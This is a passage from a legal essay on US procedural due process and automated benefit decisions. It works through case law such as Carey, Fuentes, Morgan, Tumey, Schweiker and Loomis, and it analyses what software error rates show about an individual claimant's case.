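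Even a student who had lost nothing was entitled to nominal damages, which Powell capped at one dollar. He called the right to procedural due process "absolute" because it "does not depend upon the merits of a claimant's substantive assertions." The right is absolute only in the sense that a person's guilt does not cancel it. Cost and other interests still affect how much procedure the government owes.

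Supporters of the accuracy view can accept most of this. Powell wrote that the rules exist to protect people from "mistaken or unjustified deprivation", and a school cannot know which students are guilty until it has heard them. The one-dollar award is harder for them to explain. When a court awards it, the court already knows that the school made no mistake, and the sum is too small to make schools more careful. In the running example, a letter of reasons costs $2, so an agency that was always right and ignored its legal costs could save money by refusing people without giving reasons and paying a dollar to anyone who sued. The award makes more sense as an acknowledgement that the school wronged the student. Powell explained it by society's interest in officials scrupulously observing procedural rights, which is compatible with either reading.

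*Marshall v. Jerrico, Inc.* (1980) more clearly supports the idea that procedure has a second purpose. A restaurant company challenged its fine for child-labour violations because such fines went back to the agency that imposed them. Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, Justice Thurgood Marshall named two central concerns of due process, preventing unjustified or mistaken deprivations and promoting "participation and dialogue by affected individuals". He cited *Carey* for both. The company lost, so the Court did not need the second concern to reach its result. Still, no justice objected to including participation, even though the Court had described the function of process in *Greenholtz* only a year earlier as reducing the risk of error.

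### People who would have lost anyway

Margarita Fuentes bought a stove and a stereo from Firestone on instalments. When she had about $200 left to pay, she and the company disagreed over servicing the stove. Firestone filled in some forms, a court clerk signed and stamped them, and later that day a deputy sheriff took the stove and the stereo from her home, before she had received any notice of the lawsuit. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down the Florida law that allowed this, along with a similar Pennsylvania law. A deputy sheriff in Pennsylvania had used that law during a custody dispute with his former wife to obtain an order to seize their son's clothes, furniture and toys.

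Justice Potter Stewart was willing to assume that the buyers had missed payments and had no defense. He thought this was immaterial, because the right to be heard does not require "an advance showing that one will surely prevail". A simple dispute could have a simple hearing, but there had to be one. Florida argued in effect that it already discouraged baseless claims by requiring creditors to post a bond worth twice the value of the goods. Stewart replied that a bond tests only how strongly the creditor believes in his own case. An agency that trusts software it has never tested likewise has little more than its own confidence to rely on. An agency that has measured a 4% error rate has better evidence, but the Court has not said how much difference such evidence would make.

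The decision was 4–3, and its requirement of a hearing before every seizure did not last. In 1974, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana procedure in which a judge controlled the seizure throughout. But the principle that a person need not show she would win at a hearing to be entitled to one has survived. The Court repeated it in *New Motor Vehicle Board of California v. Orrin W. Fox Co.*, which concerned a California law that let car dealers protest against the arrival of a new competitor. Fewer than 1% of protests succeeded, and a dissenting opinion suggested that the right to protest therefore had little value. The majority answered that so few protests might succeed only because the law was deterring manufacturers. Similarly, an agency's low rate of successful appeals could mean that its staff take more care because they know people can appeal. However, the Court was defending California's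 decision to offer hearings and did not hold that the Constitution required them.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered the agency's argument most directly in *Peralta v. Heights Medical Center* (1988), when it ruled for a man who admitted that he had no defense. The hospital had sued Peralta for about $5,600 because he had guaranteed an employee's medical bill. He said that nobody had served him. When he failed to appear, the trial court entered judgment against him, and a constable sold his land to pay it. The Texas courts refused to reopen the case on the ground that Peralta would lose again.

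The Supreme Court called this reasoning "untenable" and reversed without dissent. Justice Byron White wrote that if Peralta had known of the suit, he might have brought the employee into it, negotiated a settlement or paid the debt. He could also have sold the land himself rather than have it sold at a constable's auction. Even if the judgment was correct about what he owed, the lack of notice kept him from choosing any of these better alternatives. The claimant in the running case has less at stake because she isn't losing land, but she too could use the information, for example to decide when to apply again.

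### When there is nothing left to dispute

In other cases, the Court refused hearings because it thought they would be pointless. New York City dismissed a probationary police officer named Velger. A railroad police force later hired him, then dismissed him after one of its officers saw his city file. According to the file, he had held a revolver to his head during training in an apparent suicide attempt. Velger argued that the city should have given him a hearing because the file damaged his reputation.

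In *Codd v. Velger* (1977), the Supreme Court rejected Velger's claim in an unsigned opinion. The purpose of such a hearing was to let a person clear his name, and Velger had never asserted that the report was substantially false. His lawyer had suggested only that the reported incident might have been a mistake or "a little horseplay". The majority contrasted him with a parolee who admits breaking the conditions of his release. The parolee may still need a hearing, because someone has to decide whether the violation justifies sending him back to prison.

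Justice John Paul Stevens objected that "the guilty as well as the innocent are entitled to a fair trial", and he worried that officials would deny hearings whenever they felt confident they were right. Automated decisions make this worry more serious because an agency can now support its confidence with figures. But the majority's rule depends on what the person disputes, not on how confident the employer is. Even an agency with an error rate of 0.1% could not use *Codd* against a claimant who says it got her facts wrong.

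The rule also presupposes that the person knows what the government holds against him. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that Velger had alleged in his complaint that he had never seen his file, and that nobody could blame him for failing to deny its contents at that stage. Velger lost because he still did not deny the report after learning of it. A claimant who receives a refusal without reasons cannot say which of the agency's findings is false until she learns what they are.

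In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), a man on the state's public sex offender register sought a hearing to show that he was not currently dangerous. The register covered everyone with a relevant conviction, regardless of dangerousness, and the state noted on the register's website that it had not assessed any individual's risk. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a hearing on a fact that was irrelevant under the law would be a "bootless exercise". Only Doe's conviction mattered, and he had already had a chance to contest that at his criminal trial. Justice Antonin Scalia compared him to a 15-year-old who wants a hearing to prove that he is a safe driver when the law sets the driving age at 16.

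### A decision made by counting points

Of these rulings, *Dixon v. Love* (1977) offers the most support for automated decisions. Illinois assigned points to each traffic offence and used a driver's total to set penalties. A driver with 20 to 44 points could lose his licence for up to two months, and one with more than 110 could lose it for at least a year. The state revoked the licence of anyone with three suspensions in ten years. Love, a truck driver, reached that limit after three speeding convictions within a year. On June 3, 1975, the state told him it would revoke his licence on June 6. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but he sued, arguing that the state owed him one before the revocation.

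Justice Harry Blackmun applied the Mathews test and ruled for the state. He found the risk of error low because the decisions were "largely automatic". A clerk might add up the points wrongly, but the driver could get that corrected by letter. Love had been able to fight each speeding charge in court and did not dispute the convictions, so he could use a hearing only to ask an official to depart from the rules. Blackmun accepted that appearing in person might make a driver feel he had received "more personal attention", but said that it would not protect any substantive right. He also praised the points system for giving drivers more precise notice of when they would lose their licences and for treating similar drivers alike, whereas deciding case by case who had shown "disrespect" for traffic laws would be subjective.

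The opinion strongly supports the accuracy view, but the facts were unusually favourable to the state. Illinois counted convictions that a driver could have contested individually, whereas the software in the running case reads medical records and draws conclusions that no court has examined. Illinois also gave written notice and kept the full hearing available. Blackmun treated the low risk of error as a reason to hold the hearing later, and did not have to consider whether a state could abolish it.

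### What the person disputes

Most of the apparent conflict between these rulings disappears once we separate the right to notice from the right to a hearing. Notice has to come first, because without it nobody can tell whether there is anything to dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court's rule for short school suspensions in *Goss v. Lopez* works this way, since every student gets notice but only one who denies the charge gets a hearing. For people who do know the government's grounds, the right to a hearing depends on what they want to argue:

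| What the person wants to argue | Must the government hear her before it acts? | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant finding is false | Often, even if she will probably lose | *Fuentes* |
| The finding is true, but an official has discretion and should use it in her favour | Sometimes | The parole rule described in *Codd* |
| The findings are true, but the agency should make an exception to a fixed rule | No | *Dixon* |
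| A fact that the law ignores is in her favour | No | *Connecticut v. Doe* |

Chicago's rules said that a principal "may" suspend a student, so Brisco could have asked for a lighter penalty. His case therefore falls outside the third row, despite the earring. The claimant in the running case belongs in the first row because she believes that she is disabled and the agency says that she is not. She stays there even though the agency is right, just as Piphus would have kept his right to a hearing even if the cigarette was marijuana.

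Procedural due process would protect her much less, however, if the score were itself the legal test rather than evidence of whether she met it. Suppose the legislature dropped its definition of disability and gave benefits to anyone whom a particular program scored at 40 or above. Her ability to work would then be as irrelevant as Doe's dangerousness, and she could dispute only whether the program had the right information and had added it up correctly. Illinois did something similar by regulation when it measured a driver's "disrespect" for the law by counting suspensions, and the Court commended it. She could still attack the new rule as irrational, or as beyond the agency's powers if the agency had written it, but those are objections to the content of the rule.

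### Proving that the error mattered

Courts often leave an agency's decision in place despite a procedural error if the error was harmless, meaning that it made no difference. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the Department of Veterans Affairs had refused disability benefits to a veteran who was blind in one eye, because it found that his military service had not caused the blindness. The department had told him what further information he needed, but not which parts he had to supply and which parts it would obtain itself. A federal appeals court had required the department to show that such errors were harmless. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach as too rigid, explaining that in ordinary civil cases the person attacking the agency's decision normally has the burden of showing harm.

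Sanders relied on a statutory right to notice, so the ruling does not directly limit the constitutional right. The two cases are also easy to reconcile on their facts. Peralta said he knew nothing about the lawsuit and did not have to show that notice would have changed the result, while Sanders knew about his claim and complained of a gap in the instructions. The silent refusal is somewhere between the two cases, because the claimant knows that she has lost but not why.

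Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal to her. In *Carey*, the schools had to prove that they would have suspended the students anyway. Under the ordinary rule for agencies, she would have to show what she would have argued had she known the reasons, which she cannot do while the agency keeps them secret. A court could avoid this problem by ordering the agency to disclose its reasons before requiring her to prove anything. The Supreme Court also left open whether judges may infer harm from the "natural effects" of some kinds of missing notice.

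A claimant who proves a violation cannot expect to receive the benefits if the refusal of benefits was correct. Some courts had been more generous before *Carey*. Oregon's highest court awarded back pay to a corrections officer whom the state had dismissed without a prior hearing. The back pay was to run until the state held a proper hearing, even though a later hearing had upheld the dismissal. In November 1977, the U.S. Supreme Court told the Oregon court to reconsider in light of *Dixon*. A rule like Oregon's would give agencies a strong reason to hold hearings on time, but it would also give people money they would not have received under a fair procedure.

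An order to change the procedure avoids that problem. Fuentes asked the court to declare Florida's procedure unconstitutional and stop the state from using it, rather than to award damages. A similar order in the running case would get the claimant little more than an explanation, but it would also help those whom the software wrongly refused, in some of its 400 errors, and who could use the reasons to prove the mistake.

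### The officials in these cases

People made the decisions in all the cases that the government lost. Piphus's principal had seen the cigarette himself, and a clerk had signed the order against Fuentes. Their involvement did not excuse the lack of a hearing, and the Court had no occasion to decide whether a machine could have provided one. The claimant in the automated appeal has had notice, reasons and a chance to argue, so *Carey* and *Peralta* give her little support.

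One phrase in *Fuentes* might help her. Stewart wrote that a creditor's bond was no substitute for an "informed evaluation by a neutral official". He was objecting to a clerk who stamped the creditor's forms without examining the claim, and in 1972 he had no reason to think about evaluators who were not officials. The phrase is more useful to the claimant whose decision an official signed without reading, because that official did little more than the clerk.

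## Whether the American Constitution cares who decides

In the 1930s, the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock businesses called market agencies could charge for trading animals at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. The market agencies complained that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and that he knew only what his staff had told him in private.

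### The one who decides must hear

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), market agencies alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had issued an order without hearing any of the case himself. The Acting Secretary had heard the argument but took no responsibility for the order. The U.S. Supreme Court held that if the allegation was true, the agencies had not received the "full hearing" that the statute required. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that weighing the evidence "is not an impersonal obligation" and that "the one who decides must hear." An official who signs a software program's decision without reading the claim divides the work in the same way, because the software examines the claim and the official is responsible for the result.

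Hughes allowed an examiner to take the evidence and assistants to sift and analyse it, provided that the Secretary then considered and appraised it. Pasquale's version of the rule, that the one who hears must decide, reverses Hughes's wording and would rule out this ordinary division of labour. Under Hughes's version, an agency could use software to summarise a disability file, but the official who signs the decision would still have to weigh the evidence.

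*Morgan*'s implications are less clear for a program that both examines the evidence and decides. Hughes said that a hearing protects people because the decider is "bound in good conscience" to consider the evidence and be guided by that alone. A program might consider all the evidence and nothing else, but few people would say it has a conscience. Hughes had no reason to ask whether the decider's conscience mattered more than how the decider treated the evidence. He also based the ruling on the statute and said he did not need to consider what the Constitution required.

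When the case returned two years later, in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court connected the statutory hearing with the "rudimentary requirements of fair play", which brought it closer to due process. The Secretary had by then testified that he had dipped into the bulky record from time to time and read the market agencies' briefs. The Court struck down the order because the department had never told the market agencies what it proposed to find, and because the Secretary had discussed the findings privately with the officials who had prosecuted the case. The market agencies therefore won mainly because they had been unable to answer the case against them, not because the Secretary had read too little.

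By 1941, the dispute had reached the U.S. Supreme Court for the fourth time, with more than half a million dollars in fees at stake. A trial court had allowed the market agencies to question the Secretary about how he studied the record and consulted his staff. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination", because nobody could question a judge in that way. Courts have since allowed such questions only in unusual cases, for example when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

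This makes the 1936 rule hard to enforce. An official must consider the evidence, but a claimant who suspects she didn't consider it can seldom question her. Computer records might help. If they show that an official approved 60 refusals in ten minutes, the claimant can argue that this is evidence of whether she read the files, not of how she reasoned. The government would answer that the 1941 ruling also covered questions about how much the Secretary had read.

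A program may be easier to examine than an official. Frankfurter wanted to protect officials' independence and responsibility, and a program has neither. A court could order an agency to rerun a decision with one fact changed without causing the harm he feared from lawyers examining judges. A claimant might therefore learn more about how the decision was made if a program refused her than if a person did.

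### Why a compromised judge is unacceptable

Ohio once allowed village mayors to try people accused of breaking its alcohol laws. The mayor of North College Hill convicted Tumey, fined him $100, and received $12 in costs that he would not have received after an acquittal. He collected $696.35 from such cases in about seven months.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the state argued that Tumey was plainly guilty and had received the smallest fine the law allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction anyway, because he "had the right to have an impartial judge" whatever the evidence against him. Because the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge", Tumey did not need to show that the $12 the mayor received for convicting him had influenced the decision.

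Later cases extended the principle to less direct interests. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the mayor kept none of the money, but his court had supplied about half of the village's income in 1964. The village argued that a defendant could get a completely new trial in another court. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the defendant was entitled to a neutral judge "in the first instance". In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), a coal company was appealing a $50 million verdict when its chairman spent about $3 million to help elect a new judge to West Virginia's highest court. The judge refused to step aside and voted to overturn the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should have withdrawn because the probability of bias was too high, without finding that he was actually biased.

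The U.S. Supreme Court went furthest in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). As Philadelphia's district attorney, Ronald Castille had approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost 30 years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he took part in reinstating Williams's death sentence. All six participating justices agreed on that result, so Castille's vote was not needed. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held that his participation violated due process and that no court could excuse it as harmless. Pennsylvania had suggested that approving the request took no longer than reading a page-and-a-half memo, but Justice Anthony Kennedy refused to assume that Castille had treated such a serious decision as a formality.

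Together with *Carey v. Piphus*, these cases show that a correct decision can violate due process. They also show, as *Carey* did not, that the violation can depend on who decided. But the problem with each judge was partiality. A program has no $12 fee to gain from a conviction, no need for campaign money, and no record as a prosecutor to defend, so a defendant in North College Hill might reasonably have preferred one to the mayor.

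The accuracy view can explain much of this law. An interested judge is more likely to make mistakes, and it is usually impossible to prove which decisions the interest affected, so a flat ban is a simple way to prevent errors. This explanation fits *Tumey* and *Ward* well but *Williams* less well, although Kennedy noted that a judge can influence colleagues even when his vote isn't needed. He also said that people must be able to see that courts are neutral to accept their decisions as legitimate. An agency with accurate software that nobody trusts would have a similar problem, and publishing better error rates might not fully solve it.

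Software can be partial even though it has no interests of its own. Suppose the agency in the running case pays its supplier $12 for each refusal. The engineers who choose the program's settings would then work for a firm that profits from refusals. To apply *Tumey*, a court would have to consider the interests of the people who control the program. That would be a modest extension, because the Court in *Ward* already looked beyond the mayor's personal gain to the village budget.

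In *In re Murchison* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the convictions of two witnesses because the judge who convicted them had also accused them of misconduct during a secret investigation. The Court reasoned that an accuser cannot be wholly disinterested in whether he is proved right. A program has no such interest, so this rule might allow a second copy of the program that refused the claimant to decide her appeal, even though it would probably repeat the first copy's mistakes.

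Courts also assume that officials will decide fairly. Justice Frankfurter wrote in the 1941 *Morgan* decision that both judges and cabinet officers "are assumed to be men of conscience and intellectual discipline". A person who alleges bias has to overcome that assumption. There is no obvious reason to extend it to a program, because the program's owner can test it for bias before using it.

### Private firms and supervised officials

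Many agencies buy their software, which raises the question of whether a private company may decide what someone receives from the government. *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) seems at first to forbid this. Congress had let the larger coal producers, together with representatives of the miners, set wages and hours binding on the rest of the industry. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated due process. It objected that Congress had given power to private people whose interests were often opposed to those of their competitors, and not even to a "presumptively disinterested" official body.

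But in *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Court unanimously allowed private decision-makers in a system much closer to the running case. Congress had hired insurance companies to administer part of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older and disabled people. If a company refused a claim and at least $100 was in dispute, the patient could have an oral hearing before an officer the company had chosen. The patient could not appeal the officer's decision. A lower court had ruled that due process required an additional hearing before a government judge.

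Justice Powell rejected that conclusion. He presumed that the hearing officers were unbiased, and the patients had not shown otherwise. The companies paid claims with federal money, so denying a claim did not increase their profits. He then applied the Mathews test and found no evidence that the officers made enough mistakes to justify the cost of an extra hearing before a government judge.

*Schweiker* is therefore among the best precedents for automated decisions, because Powell treated a different kind of decision-maker as one more safeguard, valuable only if it would reduce errors enough. Patients who wanted a government judge needed evidence that one would make fewer errors, and a claimant who wants a human reviewer might need the same evidence. The analogy is incomplete, though, because every Medicare hearing officer was a person who could listen to the patient.

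Private involvement is also easier to defend when an agency keeps the final say. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a system in which a private company helps calculate how much telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service. The Federal Communications Commission can change the company's proposals, but under its rules a proposal counts as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. An agency that could overrule its software but rarely did might rely on this ruling, although setting an industry-wide charge is much less personal than refusing one woman's claim.

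### Officers of the United States

The Constitution's Appointments Clause gives the federal government another reason to keep people in charge. It specifies who may appoint "Officers of the United States", people who hold continuing federal positions and exercise significant authority. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the agency's hearing judges were officers and that its staff had lacked the power to appoint them. One of those judges had found Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, liable for misleading clients. The Court ruled that Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before a different judge, and he did not have to prove that the first had decided his case wrongly.

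*Carr v. Saul* (2021) applied this reasoning to disability benefits. Six people whose claims had failed before Social Security judges objected that the agency's lower-level staff had appointed those judges. The government replied that the claimants should have raised this objection during their hearings. The Supreme Court disagreed, which opened the way to new hearings. So a claimant who was correctly refused benefits can sometimes have the refusal set aside because the official who made it was improperly appointed. That objection concerns the official's lawful authority rather than the fairness of the hearing.

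Software could hardly hold such an office. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that current law treats AI as property, which has no legal rights or duties. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny it legal personhood. The Constitution also requires federal officers to take an oath. So if a program makes decisions that carry significant federal authority, a properly appointed officer will have to be responsible for them.

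*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) suggests how much that officer would have to do. Three patent judges had cancelled a medical company's patent, and no superior in the executive branch could review their decision. The Supreme Court held that this gave the judges more power than their method of appointment allowed, so it let the director of the patent office review their decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the director did not have to review every case, as long as he had the discretion to do so. By this logic, an agency head who could reverse any of the software's 10,000 decisions might satisfy the clause without reviewing any of them. A court could still distinguish *Arthrex*, because properly appointed people made the first decision in that case.

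A more recent ruling strengthened the President's responsibility for agencies. According to Caputo, *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) ended Congress's power to protect the heads of independent expert agencies from removal by the President. He argues that the Court wants the public to be able to tell who is responsible for what government does, which he distinguishes from the public's ability to understand the reasons for a decision. A claimant may know that the President is ultimately responsible for the agency that refused her without knowing what was wrong with her file.

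### Juries and life-tenured judges

The clearest constitutional rule about who decides is the right to a jury. A person accused of a serious crime can insist on one, even if a judge would make fewer mistakes. Huq argues that if the Sixth Amendment prevents a judge from replacing a jury, it must also prevent a machine from doing so. This is a strong argument for the question of guilt. It also covers facts that would raise a sentence above its normal maximum, because the Court requires a jury to find them. It doesn't cover most other sentencing decisions, which judges make.

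The Court has also returned some decisions from agencies to juries. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that people the government accuses of securities fraud can have a jury trial before they pay a civil penalty. The ruling does not help the claimant in the running case, because the Court listed public benefits among the matters that Congress may leave to agencies. For the same reason, she cannot demand a federal judge with the protections of Article III, the part of the Constitution that creates the federal courts.

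Article III judges serve "during good Behaviour," and Congress cannot cut their pay. These protections were written for a person who might otherwise rule timidly for fear of losing a job or salary. A program has no such fear, but whoever controls its updates can change how it decides every future case, which is more power than Congress would have over a judge whose salary it could cut. To keep an AI judge independent, a court would need to protect the program's settings from political pressure at least as well as the Constitution protects a judge's pay.

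The Appointments Clause, Article III and the Seventh Amendment's right to a jury in civil cases do not bind the states, so Arkansas or Idaho could not violate them by automating its Medicaid decisions. States must provide juries only in serious criminal cases. Their residents would have to challenge the automation under due process, state law or a federal statute.

### Did due process first mean a judge?

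Nathan Chapman and Michael McConnell offer a historical reason why due process itself might specify who decides. In *Due Process as Separation of Powers* (2012), they argue that the phrase, from its roots in Magna Carta, required more than fair procedure: the executive could take someone's life, liberty or property only under existing law and after a court had applied that law to the case. On their account, a legislature also could not bypass the courts by passing a statute that took one person's property.

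If they are right, an executive agency cannot make the final decision to take someone's property, whether it uses software or a caseworker. The argument is about the difference between courts and agencies, so it gives no particular reason to prefer a human official to a program within an agency. It might even hurt the claimant in the running case, because lawyers of the founding period generally regarded government benefits as privileges, not as the kind of property that only a court could take away.

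Other historical evidence makes the argument less decisive. In *Murray's Lessee v. Hoboken Land & Improvement Co.* (1856), Treasury officials had calculated that a customs collector owed the government more than a million dollars and ordered the seizure of his property without going to court first. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure because English and American governments had long collected such debts this way. Max Crema and Lawrence Solum argued in *The Original Meaning of "Due Process of Law" in the Fifth Amendment* (2022) that "process" originally meant mainly formal court documents such as summonses. On their reading, the clause originally had very little bearing on who must decide.

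Even if due process requires a court, it is still an open question whether the judge has to be a person. Every judge in 1791 was human, but that is much weaker evidence than the history Chief Justice Taft partly relied on in *Tumey*, where he found no English tradition of paying judges only if they convicted. English courts had long known about judges with money at stake and had rejected them, but they had never considered a machine. The Supreme Court also warned in *Hurtado v. California* (1884) against treating old procedures as the only ones that due process allows.

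### The risk score in Wisconsin

The American ruling most often cited for a right to a human decision is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to using the car without its owner's consent, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

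Before the sentencing, officials gave the judge a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. It uses the person's criminal record and answers to an interview, and compares him with other offenders. Loomis scored high on every risk measure. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

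Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company treated its method as a trade secret, that the score denied him an individualized sentence because it described people like him, and that the program improperly took his gender into account.

All the justices agreed that Loomis was not entitled to a new sentence. On secrecy, the majority reasoned that he could see the scores and check the information about himself that the program used. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) explains that this distinguished his case from earlier ones in which judges used reports that defendants could not see or deny. But this distinction concerns only the inputs. Loomis could correct a wrong date of arrest, but he could not find out how many points the program gave it or whether those points were justified. The Houston judge who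 considered secret teacher scores a year later was much more troubled by this kind of secrecy.

The majority rejected the argument about gender because men reoffend more often than women, so a program that ignored gender would be less accurate. Loomis had also not shown that the judge relied on his gender. Accuracy therefore helped the state on this point, but the majority did not treat it as sufficient overall. It said that the score would raise a due process problem if it determined the sentence, because it described a group and not the individual. It therefore imposed several conditions:

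- A judge may use the score to help decide whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what the terms of supervision should be.
- A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how long the sentence should be.
- The judge must identify other factors that independently support the sentence.
- The report must warn judges about the program's limits.

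The warnings cover the program's secret method, its use of group data, Wisconsin's failure to check it against the state's own population, and research that questioned whether such programs rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that the court allowed the score by "circumscribing its use", as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand the program well enough. Her colleagues had refused to let the program's maker file a brief.

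The conditions are difficult to apply together. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether someone can safely stay out of prison, but that is close to deciding whether to imprison him. The requirement of independent support is also weaker than it sounds, because the same facts can support more than one sentence. Suppose a defendant's record would justify either probation or two years in prison. A high score could persuade the judge to choose prison, and she could then truthfully say that the record independently supported her choice. In Loomis's case, the majority accepted that the score had only corroborated a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect Loomis's due process rights.

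Huq reads the ruling as preventing the full automation of bail decisions, so that "there must be a human judge in the loop." This goes somewhat beyond what the court decided. Loomis's case was about sentencing, and nobody had proposed removing the judge. The court's reasons also had little to do with the difference between people and machines. All of its concerns would still apply if a psychologist had calculated the same score by hand, using the same secret weights and group data. Some would not apply to a program that used Loomis's whole file, showed how it reached its score, and had passed tests on Wisconsin offenders.

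So *Loomis* is better understood as a limit on how much weight a judge may give one kind of evidence. In practice it still kept a human judge in charge, because Wisconsin law gave a judge the job of weighing the other factors. It binds only Wisconsin courts. The U.S. Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views in March 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records, and declined to hear the case that June.

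### Would an AI judge be constitutional?

No American court appears to have ruled on whether due process allows a decision that is accurate and open to a full challenge but that no person made. The disputes that have reached judgment involved programs that were secret, badly designed or only advisory. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) finds that American courts have been more cautious about AI than those in Brazil and China, partly because of their early experience with risk scores and their concern for due process. This caution probably helps explain why the question hasn't come up, since no one can challenge an agency for automating its appeals until it has done so.

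If the claimant in the running case brought such a challenge, her lawyers would emphasise Hughes's statement that the duty to weigh evidence is not impersonal. The agency would answer that he was interpreting a statute, and that under *Schweiker* she needs evidence that a human reviewer would make fewer mistakes. She has none, because the agency's staff are wrong three times as often as its software. Under the Mathews test as courts now apply it, the agency would probably win, unless the judges concluded that a "hearing" has always meant that a person listens.

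The agency's answer assumes that someone can show its software to be more accurate. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody writing about AI judges had directly addressed how to show this. He suggests measuring how well an AI judge predicts what higher courts do with lower judges' decisions. This would give the researcher answers to check against, but it would count the higher courts' mistakes as correct. He also suggests building a program that reproduces the majority view of qualified human judges. For this he relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority of a group will be right more often than a typical member if each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent.

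If three members of the agency's staff decided each claim by majority vote, and each was independently wrong 12% of the time, the panel would be wrong in about 4% of cases (3 × 0.12² × 0.88 + 0.12³), the same as the software's error rate. The agency could therefore match its software without giving up human decisions, but it would need roughly three times the staff. The real gain would be smaller, because officials with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

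Hasday uses baseball as an example of an AI judge whose accuracy almost everyone accepts. Human umpires are wrong about 8% of the time when judging whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, while the automated system is accurate to within fractions of an inch. Baseball officials still had to choose which strike zone the system should apply, because umpires had never followed the written definition exactly. In 2026, Major League Baseball adopted a version of the system in which a human umpire makes the first call and players can appeal a limited number of calls to the machine.

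## What a low error rate proves about one person's case

If the claimant in the running case sued, the agency's best evidence would be that its software gets only 4% of claims wrong. But that is the error rate across 10,000 decisions, and it doesn't show whether her claim was one of the errors.

### Counting the same errors in different ways

An overall error rate combines two kinds of mistake, refusing people who qualify and paying people who don't. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants meet the legal definition of disability, and the software's 400 mistakes are 320 wrongful refusals and 80 wrongful awards. Suppose also that the staff are more lenient, and their 1,200 mistakes are 300 wrongful refusals and 900 wrongful awards.

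| Measure | Software | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, out of all decisions | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 1,200 of 10,000 (12%) |
| Wrong refusals, out of all refusals | 320 of 6,240 (5.1%) | 300 of 5,400 (5.6%) |
| Wrong awards, out of all awards | 80 of 3,760 (2.1%) | 900 of 4,600 (19.6%) |
| Wrong refusals, out of all qualified applicants | 320 of 4,000 (8%) | 300 of 4,000 (7.5%) |

On these assumptions, the software's entire advantage comes from paying fewer people who do not qualify. That saves public money, which counts as a government interest under the Mathews test. But the test's second factor concerns wrongful deprivations, and the software refuses slightly more qualified people than the staff do. An agency that relies on accuracy in court should therefore have to report wrongful refusals separately.

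A program can have a low overall error rate and still refuse every person entitled to benefits. If only 400 of the 10,000 applicants qualified, a program that refused everybody would also have an error rate of 4%.

None of these rates shows whether a particular decision is correct. The refusal of the claimant's application is correct because the example stipulates that it is. A judge who didn't know that could only estimate the chance of a mistake, and the estimate would depend on which group the judge put her in. The chance is 4% for a claim picked at random and 5.1% for a refusal. If she is one of the 1,000 claimants whom the software scored close to the line, it could be 30%, as in an earlier example. All three figures can be true at once. The narrowest group is usually the best guide, but if the judge keeps adding details about her, she will eventually be the only person in the group,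 and there will be no rate to consult.

The word "correct" is also ambiguous when a claimant has to prove her case. If a disabled woman sends in no medical records, refusing her claim follows the rules on proof but gets the facts wrong. An agency that counts such refusals as correct will report a lower error rate than one that counts them as mistakes. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) adds that the rules on who must prove what are often complex and unwritten, and that an AI system that decided a weak case without applying them would bypass a basic part of procedural justice.

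### The reversal rates in Mathews

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, groups supporting Eldridge told the U.S. Supreme Court that the reversal rate for an agency's decisions to stop disability benefits was 58.6%, while the government put it at 3.3%. A footnote in Justice Powell's opinion shows that the two figures were calculated from different groups of people. Out of every 1,000 people whose benefits the agency stopped, about 122 eventually won a reversal. Roughly three quarters of them won at reconsideration, which typically took two months. The government excluded these people because they had not waited long, which left 33, or 3.3%. The 58.6% was the success rate among people who lost at reconsideration and appealed again. If all the figures describe the same cases, only about 56 of the 1,000 went that far.

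Neither figure is the share of terminations that were wrong. People who appeal twice probably have stronger cases than average, so 58.6% is too high. But the government's figure counts everyone who gave up as correctly terminated. Of the 1,000 people, 89 won at reconsideration and 56 appealed again, which leaves 855 who gave up. If the agency was wrong about only a tenth of them, its true error rate was about 21%.

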